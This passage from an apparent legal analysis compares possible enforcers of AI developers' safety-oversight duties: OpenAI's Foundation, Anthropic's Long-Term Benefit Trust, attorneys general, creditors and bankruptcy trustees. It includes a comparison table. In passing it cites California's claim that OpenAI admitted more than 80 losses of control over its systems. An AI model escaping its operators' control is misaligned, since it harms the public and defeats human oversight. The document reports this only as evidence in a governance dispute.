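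All this would change if a court removed the Foundation's present directors at an attorney general's request. Their successors could appoint a new board at OpenAI Group, and that board could sue the old directors in the company's own name. No derivative suit would be needed, so the demand requirement would not arise. The new board would also control all the company's records, including emails that stockholders normally cannot get under section 220. This would be the most direct way for a state to bring about a true oversight claim, but it would first require a drastic court order.

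### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

No charity controls the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

They are freer than the OpenAI Foundation to act against the board, because they are not directors themselves. They probably have standing to sue, but they would be more likely to replace directors who ignored a danger, or to ask them privately to change course.

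Trustees can also neglect their duties, and it is unclear who would then hold them to account. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees fail them. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim and has no beneficiaries, so someone else must have the right to enforce it. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's legal advisers Morley and colleagues (2023) wrote that the company can enforce it, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough, but they did not give the percentage or the period.

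The *Harvard Law Review* chapter calls this arrangement curious. The trust is supposed to restrain profitable but reckless development, yet the people who can enforce its terms are those who would profit from such development. They might sue a trustee who damaged the company, but would have little reason to sue one who let it take dangerous risks. The company is a poor enforcer too, since its board would be suing the people who elected most of it. An attorney general might argue that the trust is charitable and therefore subject to state supervision, but lacks the settled right to intervene that exists for the OpenAI Foundation.

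Gioino reports that a supermajority of investors can also end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that predates the listing, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The founders and employees can overrule the trust for now, but Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. However, he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

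### Would these guardians use their power?

Two studies from Harvard reach different conclusions about bodies such as the Foundation and the trust. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), law professor Jesse Fried and doctoral candidate Idan Reiter call the members of these bodies "self-appointed mission guardians" and worry that they will use too much power. Fried and Reiter found only one earlier company where such people could override investors.

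When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and choose its own successors. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the brand's Israeli distributor. Several American states sold Unilever investments in response, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the distributor permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the board had tried to prevent. Fried and Reiter conclude that the board harmed both the investors and its own cause.

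They see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to fire Altman, after which the directors most worried about safety left. Fried told Gioino that he thinks Anthropic's arrangement is better because investors can dismiss the guardians, who will therefore avoid pushing too far. If OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to relax the 2025 agreements.

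*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts that the people guarding an AI developer's social commitments will give in to commercial pressure. The title refers to a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that market pressure gradually makes a company drop such commitments. Their theory concerned stockholders of listed companies, but the chapter argues that at a private AI developer the greater pressure comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who also have a large stake in future profits. OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their investors' formal power but still depended on scarce engineers and on big technology companies' computing capacity. The chapter cites the pressure from OpenAI's staff and Microsoft that got Altman reinstated in 2023.

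Both accounts suggest that guardians would probably rather act quietly than sue the company's directors. If Fried and Reiter are right, a lawsuit could provoke investors into removing the guardians or weakening their powers. If the chapter is right, employees and suppliers would press the guardians to drop the case.

Both studies rest on little evidence. Fried and Reiter rely on three companies, and the dispute at Ben & Jerry's was about politics, not a danger to the public. The chapter appeared before OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's listing. Kolter's testimony also fits neither theory very well, because his committee delayed models at least twice without being overruled or setting off a crisis. Guardians may find it easier to delay a product for a few weeks than to dismiss a popular chief executive.

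### Creditors and bankruptcy trustees

A company's lenders and suppliers normally have no say in whether it sues its directors. They have contracts, and as long as the company can pay its debts, its stockholders bear the losses from bad oversight. If it becomes insolvent, its creditors bear further losses. In *Gheewalla* (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court held that creditors can bring derivative suits against a corporation's directors when it is insolvent, but not when it is merely close to insolvency. The *CML* case showed that creditors of an LLC cannot bring such suits even in insolvency, so OpenAI's lenders could not have brought one over the operating business before October 2025.

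If the company files for bankruptcy, its claims against directors become part of the estate, the pool of assets available to pay its debts. A bankruptcy trustee can then bring them, but individual stockholders and creditors generally cannot. In 2008, a Delaware bankruptcy judge let a trustee's oversight claim go ahead against the former top lawyer of World Health Alternatives, a medical staffing company, for allegedly failing to monitor its false financial reports. In many large bankruptcies, there is no trustee and the existing managers stay in charge, so a committee of creditors may have to ask the judge for permission to sue.

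A bankruptcy trustee would have better access to evidence than any other plaintiff, because they take over the company's files and can waive its right to keep legal advice secret. They would also have no future business with the directors to protect. Any recovery would go first to creditors, who after an AI disaster might include the people it had injured. The suit could therefore help compensate outsiders, whose harm an ordinary derivative suit mostly leaves out.

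But a bankruptcy trustee can act only after the company has failed. Anthropic had raised far more cash than it had spent when it listed, and investors were still offering OpenAI billions of dollars in late 2026. Probably only a collapse in the AI market or an enormous liability would bankrupt either company. The directors' insurance would then cover very little of the damage. The campaign groups' complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's listing papers that a catastrophic incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite.

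### Public and private enforcement compared

| Enforcer | Duty enforced | Access to evidence | Incentive to act | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholder | Oversight, owed to the company | Board papers, then court-ordered disclosure | Tiny share of recovery; lawyers' fee | Directors or insurers pay the company |
| Attorney general, as in California's suit | Honest business practices; not endangering the public | Subpoena | Public office and political support | Injunction and penalties |
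| Attorney general, under charity law | Foundation directors' duty to its mission | Subpoena; notices and reports under the agreements | Same | New directors; money for the charity |
| Donor or injured user | Terms of a gift; duties to users | Court-ordered disclosure | Personal loss or grievance | Damages or an injunction |
| OpenAI Foundation | Oversight; mission-only rule on safety | Kolter's seat as observer; committee reviews | Mission, but nearly all its directors would be defendants | Stop a release; replace directors; sue |
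| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Balancing and oversight | Depends on trust and company documents | Mission, without a financial stake | Replace directors; possibly sue |
| Bankruptcy trustee | Oversight, owed to the company | All the company's files | Duty to recover money for creditors | Directors or insurers pay the estate |

One argument for relying on public enforcement is that the harm can fall on people outside the company. Hugging Face suffered the July break-in, and the people most at risk from the next one may never have dealt with OpenAI. A stockholder can recover only what the company lost, which may be nothing if the company never has to pay the victims. An attorney general can ask a judge to stop the practice before it costs OpenAI anything. California also did not need a plaintiff who had bought stock at the right time and was willing to antagonize the company.

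A state can also demand far more than board minutes, although it may have to fight for the documents. California says in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Even so, the state obtained the admission about more than 80 losses of control, which no stockholder is known to have done.

Public enforcement also has weaknesses. An attorney general has a limited budget and many other duties, and may choose cases partly for publicity. Delaware's attorney general may also be reluctant to seem hostile to companies incorporated there, because the state earns much of its revenue from them. Hart and Zingales argue more generally that governments cannot regulate every harm perfectly, and that preventing some harms inside a company costs less than cleaning up afterwards. If OpenAI's stockholders bear a penalty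 and its directors pay none of it, the directors may not change their behaviour much unless the stockholders pressure them.

Lawsuits by public officials and stockholders can also reinforce each other. The *Caremark* case followed a government investigation of illegal payments to doctors, which cost the company about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Its stockholders then sued the directors for allowing the payments. If California wins a large penalty from OpenAI, the company will have a measurable loss, and the state's evidence may show what its directors knew. Anyone who owned OpenAI Group stock in July 2026 and has kept some of it could then sue to recover that loss for the company, probably until the summer of 2029.
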